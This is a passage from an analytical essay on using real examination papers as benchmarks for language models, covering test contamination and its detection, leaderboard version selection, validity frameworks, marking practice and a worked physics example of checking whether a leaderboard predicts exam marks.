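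Whether to keep the original page layout is harder to decide. One can argue that a physics examination should test physics, and that a model shouldn't lose marks because a figure is on the wrong side of the page. Examination boards give blind candidates adapted papers for much the same reason. But reading a graph is part of physics, and cropping the right figure and placing it next to the right question does some of the candidate's work. The best solution is to test the same questions in both forms. The clean version shows how well the model handles the subject matter, and the difference between the two scores shows what a student would lose by uploading the page as it is.

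The case for reproducing time limits is weaker. Examination boards limit time partly because halls and invigilators are available only for a limited period, and partly because candidates who know the material well tend to work faster. Neither reason applies to a model that can finish a paper in minutes. There is also no sensible way to convert minutes into tokens, so a limit of 3,200 tokens doesn't correspond to the time allowed in any real examination.

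Without a limit, a model can gain marks simply by using more computing power, as the GPT-5 series did on the Korean mathematics paper. The best score alone would mislead a user who pays by the token or wants an answer quickly. Publishing scores at several budgets, and telling the model its budget each time, would be more useful. If a single limit is necessary, applying it to the whole paper makes more sense than applying it to each question, since human candidates also have to decide how to divide their time between questions.

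## Questions the model has already seen

Examination boards keep papers secret until candidates sit them. But most benchmarks stay online for years, often with their answers, and developers train models on text collected from much of the web. Researchers use the term "contamination" when test questions or answers appear in the training data.

Suppose that a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's questions and answers the rest with its true accuracy, a. Its observed score is

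score = c + (1 − c)a.

If a model has already seen 20% of a benchmark's questions (c = 0.2) and answers all of those correctly, and it answers 70% of the rest correctly (a = 0.7), it scores 0.76. On a new examination of the same difficulty, it would score 0.70.

If a model has memorised a fraction c of the questions and its true accuracy is a, its score rises by c(1 − a), because memorising an answer helps only where the model would otherwise have been wrong. Memorising a fifth of the questions adds six points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70%, but only two points at 90%. If every model has memorised a fifth of the questions, their order stays the same and the gaps between them shrink by a fifth. Unequal exposure can change the order. A model with a true accuracy of 74% that has memorised only 5% of the questions would score 75.3%, and would rank below the 70% model, which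 scores 76% after memorising a fifth.

### How exposure happens

Developers can most easily remove exact copies of benchmark questions, by searching the training text for long runs of matching words. This search misses paraphrases, translations and forum threads where people discuss a solution. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, cite an experiment in which a Llama model with only 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU after training aimed at those tests. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) used recent, paywalled mock papers for a financial analysts' qualification, but still could not rule out that reconstructions of the questions had reached the models.

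Training on similar questions is harder to judge, since students do the same when they practise on past papers. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on gaokao material, and its scores also rose on MMLU and MATH, which looks like learning. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found a much narrower effect when they trained models on conversations from Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test made from Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. It brought little benefit on other tasks, so a gain of this kind would not carry over to an examination.

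### Choosing which version to submit

A developer can also inflate a score without training on any test questions by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies do this privately. Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4 in 2025.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect ratings. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

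The ratings of the identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that margin, the best rating would on average be about 20 points too high, an example of the winner's curse. The ratings of versions that really differ would spread out more. How much more is unclear from the simulations, because the paper reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for ten versions in another.

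The chosen version may well be better at pleasing Arena's voters, but that is weak evidence that it can finish a chemistry paper. Customers may also get a different version, because Arena did not require the two to match. Several of the researchers behind some of this evidence work at Cohere, which competes on Arena and so has an interest in the findings. The researchers also could not see the ratings of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained.

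### Looking for memorised questions

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used three methods to check whether models had been exposed to MMLU questions. They first searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if the search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 66.7% in philosophy, or six of the nine.

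GPT-4o then rewrote 100 other questions to describe their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.6.

Memory of the original wording could cause such a fall, but an indirect description also gives the model slightly more to work out, and GPT-4o may find its own rewordings easier than other models do. Reddy and Karmakar argue that the biggest falls, in professional law and moral scenarios, agree with the web search results. That agreement is weak, because neither subject is among the 15 with the most matches.

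In the third test, Reddy and Karmakar hid either a word of the question or one of its wrong options and had the models restore it. This flagged 72.5% of the questions. They compare this with a chance rate close to zero, but a reader can often guess a missing word from its context without having seen the question. DeepSeek-R1 never restored a word or an option exactly, and it got only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing. They attribute these results to an unusual form of memory, but a fault in how they extracted the model's answers seems more likely.

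The web search is the most reliable of the three methods, but it shows only that a question is online. The study's estimate that exposure adds about four points to MMLU scores is a calculation rather than a measurement. It multiplies accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

Liang and colleagues compared public benchmarks with questions that no model could have seen. Every six months their system, ArxivRoll, generates a private test from new research papers, uses it once and then publishes it. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences or pick the passage that comes next. For a public score P and a private score F in the same field, they measure the gap as

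2(P − F) / (P + F).

A model that scores 60% on the public test and 30% on the private one gets 0.67. Alibaba's Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi models had the largest gaps.

However, the private questions are nothing like MMLU's, so the gap also reflects the unfamiliar task. Liang and colleagues also cut off answers after 50 tokens, which is too short for a model that reasons before it answers. On the computer science ordering questions, where guessing would give about 25%, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 2.0% and Qwen3-14B scored 4.7%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31.0%. Memorising public benchmarks can't explain scores so far below chance. These gaps are therefore poor estimates of how much a model has already seen of the public benchmarks, though ArxivRoll is a sensible way to produce unseen questions.

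### Whether exposure changes the order

A detection method is easier to trust if researchers have tested it on models whose exposure to the questions they know. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used the published answers of 74 small Llama 2 models that another team had deliberately trained on known material. For each model, they calculated the difference in accuracy between original and reworded questions, then subtracted the difference for the same model before that training. The subtraction matters because rewording can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, models that had not trained on the questions did about 21 points worse on the reworded versions.

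| What the model trained on | Extra accuracy on the original wording (points) |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's ordinary training questions | −1.2 |
| The test questions, one pass | +6.2 |
| The test questions, standard training | +18.7 |
| Reworded test questions | −9.1 |

The method detected direct exposure and did not flag ordinary training, but it missed the models trained on reworded questions. Comparing reworded questions with newly written ones detected those models.

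Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on the original and the reworded questions of four benchmarks, including MMLU. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect a distortion, since a model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on the reworded version. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs of unequal exposure. The largest effect was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

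This is the best evidence that exposure to the questions affects models' leaderboard scores more than their ranking. The comparison covers models from 2024 and earlier and can't detect exposure that all models share. Like other high overall correlations, this one is also weak evidence for how to order models that are nearly tied at the top.

Exposure can matter more when models have different training cutoffs, the dates when their training data end. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, and a model with a late cutoff may have already seen the outcomes. Accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher on questions that had resolved before the cutoff. Model rankings on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with rankings on the 94 questions whose outcomes no model could have known, though part of that disagreement is probably because the second set was smaller and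 partly different. Exposure may also matter less for exams, because a single news report can contain the whole answer to a forecasting question, while reading about a physics problem may not be enough to solve it.

### Papers from before and after the cutoff

Because examinations are dated, a model's marks on papers set before its training cutoff can be compared with its marks on later ones. The model may have trained on the earlier papers but not on the later ones, so a drop in marks could indicate that it had already seen the earlier questions. It could also mean that the later papers were harder, since difficulty varies from year to year even when the examination board intends to keep it constant.

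Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, using human results to correct for differences in difficulty. They matched the marks that put human contestants at the same percentile in each year. If the mark for the top tenth of contestants falls by seven points, for example, a model near that mark should also lose about seven points. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 paper than this correction predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition that developers are less likely to have included in training data.

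The 40-point excess is hard to explain without exposure, because the other models faced the same problems. Smaller excesses are less certain evidence of exposure. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so ten percentage points is three problems. If three problems in 2024 happened to suit language models better than people, nearly every model would appear to have seen the exam. An excess shared by many models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

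New exam papers can also contain problems that are not new. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the AIME 2025 problems and one from HMMT were already online in a similar form. Most were easy, and they made little difference to the results.

A comparison by date can be almost uninterpretable if it doesn't correct for difficulty. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions based on sources from after their cutoff as on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on the newer questions and 59.6% on the older ones. Having seen a question is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the newer questions were probably easier, or there were too few of them for a reliable comparison (GPT-5.4 had three). Easier new questions could hide a real effect of exposure. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference between puzzles from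 before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129), but it tested only a handful of models and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) compared exams from different years without using marks. They asked models to pick out the original wording of an exam question from altered versions. Llama-3.3-70B's estimated exposure was about 18% for the 2015 exams and 13.5% to 18% for the 2026 exams, which didn't exist when Meta released the model. Most of the apparent exposure to the older exams is therefore probably a false positive.

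### High marks on unseen papers

Even on an unseen exam, a mark may not mean the same for a model as for a student. Lei and colleagues gave the June 2024 gaokao to models released before the exam. Fifty-four teachers marked the written answers without knowing that they came from AI.

Lei and colleagues then checked whether the AI models did worse on harder questions, as students do. They used the Rasch model, which is the Epoch formula with the slope fixed at 1, so that the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. The curve fitted badly, with an R² of −0.23, which means it predicted the results less well than using the average score for every question. The AI models did about as well on the last questions of an exam paper as on the first, although the last ones were harder.

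Lei and colleagues concluded that high scores don't reflect human-like ability. Earlier exposure can't explain this, since the models had not seen the exam papers. The result shows that the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people, so a teacher can't assume that a model that solves the hardest problem will also solve the easy ones. A model's total mark may still be a good guide to its total the next year. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now more than two years old.

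### Well-tested questions and unseen questions

Errors in questions that teachers have used for years are more likely to have been found, because many students have worked through them and some will have complained about a wrong answer or an ambiguous phrase. The problems in *Classroom Final Exam* had been used in this way, but they came from public course pages, so models may have seen them in training. The unpublished problems in *TheoPhysEval* avoided that risk, but several had mistaken solutions.

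A question can be online without its answer. Lasik and colleagues searched for questions from the autumn 2023 edition of Poland's final medical examination. Of the 194 pages returned, 169 had the question but only 36 had the correct answer, mainly because many pages belonged to revision sites that charge for the answers. For the specialists' examination, they found no page with both a question and its correct answer. Lasik and colleagues used a language model to judge the pages, so the counts are approximate, but they suggest that a question's age alone is a crude measure of risk.

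According to Lei and colleagues, the gaokao's setters spend two months in a sealed environment and try the questions on recruited students. This is expensive, but it produces questions that are both tested and unseen. Benchmark builders can use this work by running models on a national paper as soon as candidates have sat it, as the Korean testers did within hours. They can then wait for the official answers, and any corrections, before marking. The models must not have web search, or they may find someone else's solutions.

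New exam papers are the best protection, and running them is fairly cheap if the answers are short. Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 running more than 50 models on seven competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that their project has continued with the 2026 papers, including the AIME and the USAMO, and *LiveK12Bench* does something similar with school papers. The main drawback is that results are less precise, because a single paper has few questions. GPT-5's average over four competitions had a margin of error of 2.4 points, but that figure treats four attempts at one problem as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about new problems. A paper is also new only to models that already exist, so next year's models will need another one, which may be harder or easier.

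Withheld exam papers, like the 2026 ones in the Greek study, stay useful as tests for longer. But outsiders can't check the questions for errors, and the owner may give only some companies access. Every test of a commercial model also sends the questions to the company that runs the model. Writing good private questions is expensive, and Humanity's Last Exam offered a $500,000 prize fund to attract contributions.

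The easiest way to deal with questions a model has already seen is to alter them. Changing the angle of the slope in a mechanics problem takes a minute and makes a memorised answer useless. Balunovic and colleagues object that the altered problem still requires the same reasoning. This is a serious drawback when testing originality, but much less serious when predicting examination marks, because next year's examination will also test familiar methods with new numbers.

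Altering a question can also make it harder. New numbers can make the arithmetic messier, and a change of format can add much more difficulty. Lasik and colleagues removed the combined options from some questions, so that models had to pick every true statement, and in others replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct". The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones, although there was little evidence that it had seen the questions before. One small model, MediPhi, gained on the Polish papers because it chose "none of the answers is correct" too often. Benchmark builders who use altered questions to measure memorisation should also give them to students, or to models that can't have seen the originals, to find out how much harder the questions have become.

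## Building a benchmark from real assessments

Building a benchmark to forecast examination marks means deciding what to ask, how to mark the answers and which conclusions the score supports. Examination boards have long faced the same decisions, and the field of educational measurement studies how to make them. Its methods suggest an order of work that begins well before anyone runs a model.

### Start from the claim

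The first step is to write down the claim that the score has to support. The claim needs to specify the exam paper, the conditions and the accuracy, because a claim like "this model is good at physics" is too vague to test. For example, the claim could be that the score predicts, to within five marks, how a model without web search will do on next June's second-year physics paper, which anyone can check in June.

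The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association and two other American bodies, treat validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. On this view, the same physics scores could be good evidence of which model will do best in a June exam but poor evidence of which would be most useful in a laboratory.

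*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as a physics benchmark without diagrams does. Or its scores can depend on something other than that ability, which may make the test too hard or too easy for some candidates. One of Messick's examples is a sight-reading test in which a musician gets a piece they have already practised. A model that has memorised the questions has the same advantage.

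Messick also makes an exception. If a test's only aim is to predict a later performance that requires reading skill as well as subject knowledge, the test may require reading skill too. A benchmark meant to forecast performance on a physics paper full of wordy questions and awkwardly placed figures should therefore include them, even though they don't test physics.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument that leads from a candidate's answers to a decision. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to this framework, lists four inferences:

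- scoring, which turns an answer into a mark;
- generalisation, which takes the mark as a sign of performance across the whole test domain;
- extrapolation, which takes it as a sign of performance in real life;
- implications, which use it to make a decision.

Suppose a lecturer sees a chatbot earn 72% on last year's take-home paper and moves the next examination to a supervised hall. The lecturer is assuming that the marker applied the scheme properly, that next year's questions will resemble last year's, that students can get similar answers at home, and that a score of 72% justifies the move.

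The guide recommends collecting evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. Scoring is nearly automatic on a multiple-choice leaderboard, so the main doubt is whether the results extrapolate to a written paper. With a benchmark made from written papers, the main doubts are about the marking and whether a few papers represent the next one. *Validation of educational assessments* gives marker training as an example of evidence for scoring, and a sampling plan and agreement between markers as examples for generalisation.

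### What 445 benchmarks did

Few benchmark builders work this way. Bean and colleagues started their review with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. For a sample of 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

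About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, 32% compared models with people, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers only conference papers, so it may not describe the tests that companies release on their own.

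Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the thing to be measured, measure nothing else, sample tasks that represent it, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply these to GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics, but they would add a withheld set of questions and an error analysis, and they want people to take more care when treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

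Two of the review's recommendations need adjusting for an examination benchmark. The first is to prefer new questions to reused ones, because builders have less control over borrowed material and models are more likely to have seen it. But if the claim is about an examination, its own question papers are the best sample of it, and new questions would add another inference to test. The second is to control for skills other than the one being measured. By Messick's exception, builders should leave in any skill that the examination itself demands.

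### Choose papers, not questions

The next step is to define the syllabus and the population of papers, meaning all the papers the claim covers. For the physics claim, these might be the June papers since the syllabus last changed. Builders should list them before they run any model, or they may end up with whichever papers were easiest to download. Of the benchmarks in the review, 12% relied entirely on readily available material, and another 27% relied on it in part.

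Benchmark builders can use every exam paper if the list is short. Otherwise, they can draw whole papers at random or sample questions according to the examiners' blueprint, which sets how many marks go to each topic and type of question. If mechanics has 40% of the marks in the blueprint, it should have 40% in the benchmark.

Benchmark builders should not select questions by how hard models find them, because that can change both the models' scores and their ranking. *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov et al., 2024) tested seven models, all now long out of date, on ten computer science examinations from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Students did worse on the questions that lecturers had labeled hard, but the two strongest models did better on them. The ranking of the models also differed between difficulty levels. A benchmark made only from the hard questions would therefore have given the two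 strongest models higher scores and produced a different ranking.

Papers from one syllabus can support a claim about that course, but they are a narrow basis for claims about physics in general. Builders who want to make broader claims can add papers from other universities, and should publish each set of results separately so that users can find the course most like their own.

Copyright is a more practical obstacle, since an exam paper on a public web page isn't necessarily free to republish. Gao and colleagues thank six instructors who explicitly authorised the release of their materials, and Dinh and colleagues released the Karlsruhe questions under a non-commercial licence. A university that won't release its papers could still test the models itself and publish only the marks. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct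 Validity*, propose a similar arrangement for hospitals, which would check public benchmarks against their own patient records and share only the results.

### Keep the structure of the paper

A question such as "use your answer to part (a)" makes no sense alone, so linked parts should stay together and the model needs to be given its own earlier answers. Figures that candidates have to read should stay as figures, because a caption used instead may already contain the observation that earns the mark.

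A benchmark also needs to keep each question's mark value. On a paper with ten questions worth two marks each and four worth 20 marks each, a model that gets full marks on the short questions and half marks on the long ones earns 60 out of 100. If the benchmark weights every question equally, the same answers score 86%. A second model that is better at long questions and worse at short ones could score higher on the real paper but lower on the benchmark.

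### Check the answers, then the marking

Reference answers need checking even when they come with the exam paper. The solutions to the Greek university entrance papers that Kyriazi and colleagues used came from a federation of private tutors, and some of the other exam papers had no published solutions. Ideally, a second specialist would solve each question without seeing the reference answer. If time is short, the specialist can start with questions on which several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the reference. They should also check a random sample of the rest, since models can make the same mistake as the reference.

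Marking should follow the official scheme, and the best markers are the people who normally use it. For *SciEx*, the Karlsruhe lecturers marked the models' answers as they would mark a student's. They didn't know which model had written each answer, but they did know that all the answers came from models. Mixing the models' scripts with students' scripts, as in the Reading trial, would remove that source of bias.

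A second marker should independently mark a sample of the scripts, because readers need to know how far two examiners typically differ to interpret a three-mark gap between two models. The same sample can test a judge model, which could then mark extra runs cheaply. In Dinh and colleagues' best setting, a judge model's marks correlated with the lecturers' at 0.948. Builders should also report the average difference in marks, which a correlation doesn't show.

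### Get the students' results

A cohort's results are worth requesting because they help readers interpret a model's score. In *SciEx*, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, averaged 59.4%, while the students averaged 45.3%. On the German scale, where 1.0 is the best grade and 4.0 is a pass, Claude averaged 2.4 and the students 3.1. Without the students' marks, readers might have thought Claude's result was weak, because the best MMLU score at the time was 88.8%.

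The full distribution of students' marks is more useful than the average because it shows how many students a model would have beaten. Students' results on each question also help, though they are a poor guide to where models will fail. In *SciEx*, the correlations between models' and students' marks on individual questions were only 0.4 to 0.6.

### Fix the conditions and hold papers back

Benchmark builders should settle the model versions, settings, tools, input format and number of attempts before testing, and publish them. If they try six prompts on an exam paper and report the best result, they have chosen a prompt that suits that paper. They can avoid this by developing the prompts and marking on older papers and leaving at least one paper unused until every choice is final.

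Withholding an exam paper from a dataset keeps it out of training data only if the paper isn't available elsewhere. Kyriazi and colleagues withheld the 2019 school entrance papers and the 2026 university entrance papers. The Greek government had published the 2019 questions online, so models could have trained on them. The 2026 papers are better protected, but only from models whose training ended before the papers came out. *LiveK12Bench* instead relies on a steady supply of new exam papers. Its software converts them into separate questions and figures, which people then check.

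Even new exam papers can become saturated. Several models already get full or nearly full marks on the CSAT. Replacing easy questions with harder ones might separate the models again, but the score would no longer predict the mark a model would get on the real exam. If every leading model gets 97% on a course's papers, that result is still useful because it clearly shows how well they perform on that course, but ranking them will require a harder course.

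Published scores should come with a margin of error that accounts for how the paper groups parts into questions. Suppose a paper has eight questions with four equal parts each, and a model gets 80% of the parts right. If the parts were independent, the standard error would be about 7 points. If the parts of each question were always right or wrong together, it would be about 14 points, because the paper would provide only eight independent results. Real papers fall in between. Builders can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole questions and recalculating the score.

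### Five benchmarks compared

The table compares five benchmarks built from real assessments.

| Benchmark | Source | Selection | Format | Marking | Human results | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SciEx* | Ten computer science examinations from Karlsruhe | Whole examinations | One question at a time, with figures and mark values | Course lecturers | Student averages for 117 of 154 questions | Public since 2024 |
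| *Classroom Final Exam* | Public course pages | No simple, open-ended or multiple-choice questions | Separate problems, some with figures | Judge model checks final values | None | Already online |
| *BLUEX v2* | Written entrance papers of two Brazilian universities, 2022–2025 | Essays and duplicates removed | Linked parts kept, captions for figures | Judge model, with equal weight for each criterion | None | Already online |
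| *LiveK12Bench* | 200 Chinese high school papers from 2026 | Questions pooled, duplicates removed | Text with cropped figures, or page images; mark values kept | Judge models, with penalties for faulty working | None | New papers, with software to add more |
| *Pass or Fail?* | Greek entrance papers, 2013–2026 | Essays removed | Text with descriptions of figures; mark values recorded | Exact match or a judge model | None | One year of each examination withheld |

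*SciEx* is the oldest of the five and the closest to a real exam sitting, but it covers only one subject at one university, gives the models one question at a time, and has been public for more than two years. *LiveK12Bench* has the newest exam papers but no students to compare the models with. *Classroom Final Exam* is the least like an exam a student would sit, which suits a study of how models reason but makes its scores a poor predictor of exam marks.

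Dinh and colleagues report that their ranking generally agrees with those of other public benchmarks, but they give no rank correlation. Kyriazi and colleagues come closest to testing models on later exam papers. They found similar rankings on withheld and public papers, but for only four models.

### Could a model write the examination instead?

Collecting exam papers, permissions and marks takes a lot of work, but a language model can write a new test in minutes. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 31% of benchmarks included questions written by a language model.

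del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, had models write practical examinations for office work, such as calculating the tax someone owes. A single model wrote the instructions, the materials, the answer key and a program to score the submissions. Out of 2,058 core tasks in business, computing and management occupations, only 149, or 7%, were suitable for a test with text alone and no tools. Thirteen models took the tests. Those released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those from 2025 averaged 66%.

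The method is cheap and easy to update. But its main check on an answer key was to mark it with a scoring program from the same model and require a score of at least 99%. A wrong answer would pass if the program contained the same mistake. The rise from 40.5% to 66% shows that the tests can distinguish older models from newer ones, but almost any test can do that. According to the paper, considerable validation work remains. The tests also cover work tasks rather than academic subjects, so they can't show that generated examinations predict marks as well as real examinations do.

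*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) offers stronger evidence for building benchmarks automatically. Its software takes sentences from research papers, cuts each one off before a technical term and measures how highly a model ranks the missing word. For example, the right word after "involved the use of an Experience" is "Replay", which completes the name of a machine learning technique. Models' results on this test correlated at 0.99 with their results on a similar test that people made from a textbook.

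That is an impressive match between two tests of the same kind, but completing a sentence is very different from solving a problem. Models also tended to do worse on these tests after being trained as chat assistants, so the version a student would use for an examination could rank below a raw version that is much worse at following the questions.

Generated questions may still be good predictors. *YourBench*'s machine-written tests ranked models correctly overall but predicted their scores in individual subjects poorly. A fair comparison would use a generated test and a set of past exam papers to predict models' scores on the same later exam, and see which prediction was closer.

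### When an examination fails to predict

Alaa and colleagues ran a test of this kind in medicine using MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark made from United States medical licensing examination questions. They matched each question to ten real cases from a large academic hospital in which the doctor's plan included the same drug or diagnosis. The models had to predict the doctor's decision from the clinical notes, without answer options.

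| Model | MedQA (%) | Hospital cases (%) | Cases matched to questions it got right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 |

MedQA scores didn't predict how accurate models would be on the cases, where average accuracy fell from 61% to 36%. Models were only nine points more accurate, on average, on cases matching questions they had answered correctly. MedQA didn't predict how the models would rank either. Alaa and colleagues describe a modest correlation, but the correlation calculated from their table is about −0.06. Of the 21 pairs of models, nine were in the same order on both tests, 11 were in opposite orders and one was tied.

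GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which may explain its low score there. Without GPT-4, seven pairs agree and seven disagree, so the conclusion hardly changes. The sample is very small, only seven models, so the 95% interval for the true correlation is wide, from about −0.8 to 0.7. The matching was also rough, because two patients on the same drug may have quite different problems.

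The hospital notes contained far more medical concepts than the tidy case descriptions in MedQA, and MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Either difference could have weakened the prediction. In Kane's terms, the weak step was extrapolation from an examination to medical practice. A benchmark that uses examination papers to predict examination marks avoids most of that extrapolation, but it still needs the same kind of test.

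### A worked example in physics

Suppose a physics department wants to know whether a general-purpose leaderboard predicts marks on its second-year examination. The figures in this example are invented. The department chooses 20 models, including the top six on the leaderboard, and three yearly papers worth 100 marks each. The third paper is newer than all the models.

Marking 60 scripts at half an hour each takes 30 hours, and having a second marker for every third script adds 10, for a manageable total of 40 hours. Reviewers spent 945 hours on the much larger *Classroom Final Exam*.

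The department uses the first two papers to fit a line,

forecast mark = a + b × leaderboard score,

and writes down a forecast for each model before anyone marks the third paper. It also sets its criteria in advance:

- The leaderboard predicts the order if at least 162 of the 190 pairs of models finish in the forecast order, a Kendall's tau of about 0.7, and so do at least 12 of the 15 pairs among the six leaders. A random order of six models would reach 12 only about 7% of the time.
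- It predicts the level if the forecasts miss by no more than five marks on average.

The table shows four possible results.

| Result | Pairs in forecast order, of 190 | Tau | Pairs among the leaders, of 15 | Average miss (marks) | What the leaderboard predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 171 | 0.80 | 13 | 14 | Order |
| B | 114 | 0.20 | 8 | 3 | Level |
| C | 171 | 0.80 | 8 | 4 | Level, and order except among the leaders |
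| D | 105 | 0.11 | 7 | 15 | Neither |

In result A, the line might be 20 + 0.9 × the leaderboard score. A model with a leaderboard score of 70 would then be forecast to get 83, but it gets 69, and most of the other models fall short by a similar amount. If the students' average also fell, from 61 to 49, the third paper was probably harder. If it stayed at 61, the models may have seen the first two papers in training, which would have made the forecasts too high.

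Result B could happen if all 20 models scored between 88 and 96 on every paper. The line would be almost flat, and a forecast of 92 would be within 4 points of any model's score.

Result C has the same overall tau as result A, but it would not help anyone choose among the leaders.

The department should also compare the leaderboard with simpler predictors. If ranking the models by release date alone gets 165 pairs right, the leaderboard's 171 is only a slight improvement. If the models' average marks on the first two papers get 178 pairs right, the department would do better to rely on its past papers.

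Twenty models are enough to detect a strong relationship, but not to measure it precisely. For a tau of 0.80, the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.89, and it would be wider if many of the models were versions of one another.

Three papers are a much smaller sample. Suppose the average mark of the same 20 models varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of six marks, which the department has to estimate from the three papers. The 95% range for the models' average on a fourth paper would extend about 30 marks either side of the forecast. With ten papers, it would shrink to about 14 marks either side. Testing another 20 models would hardly narrow it.
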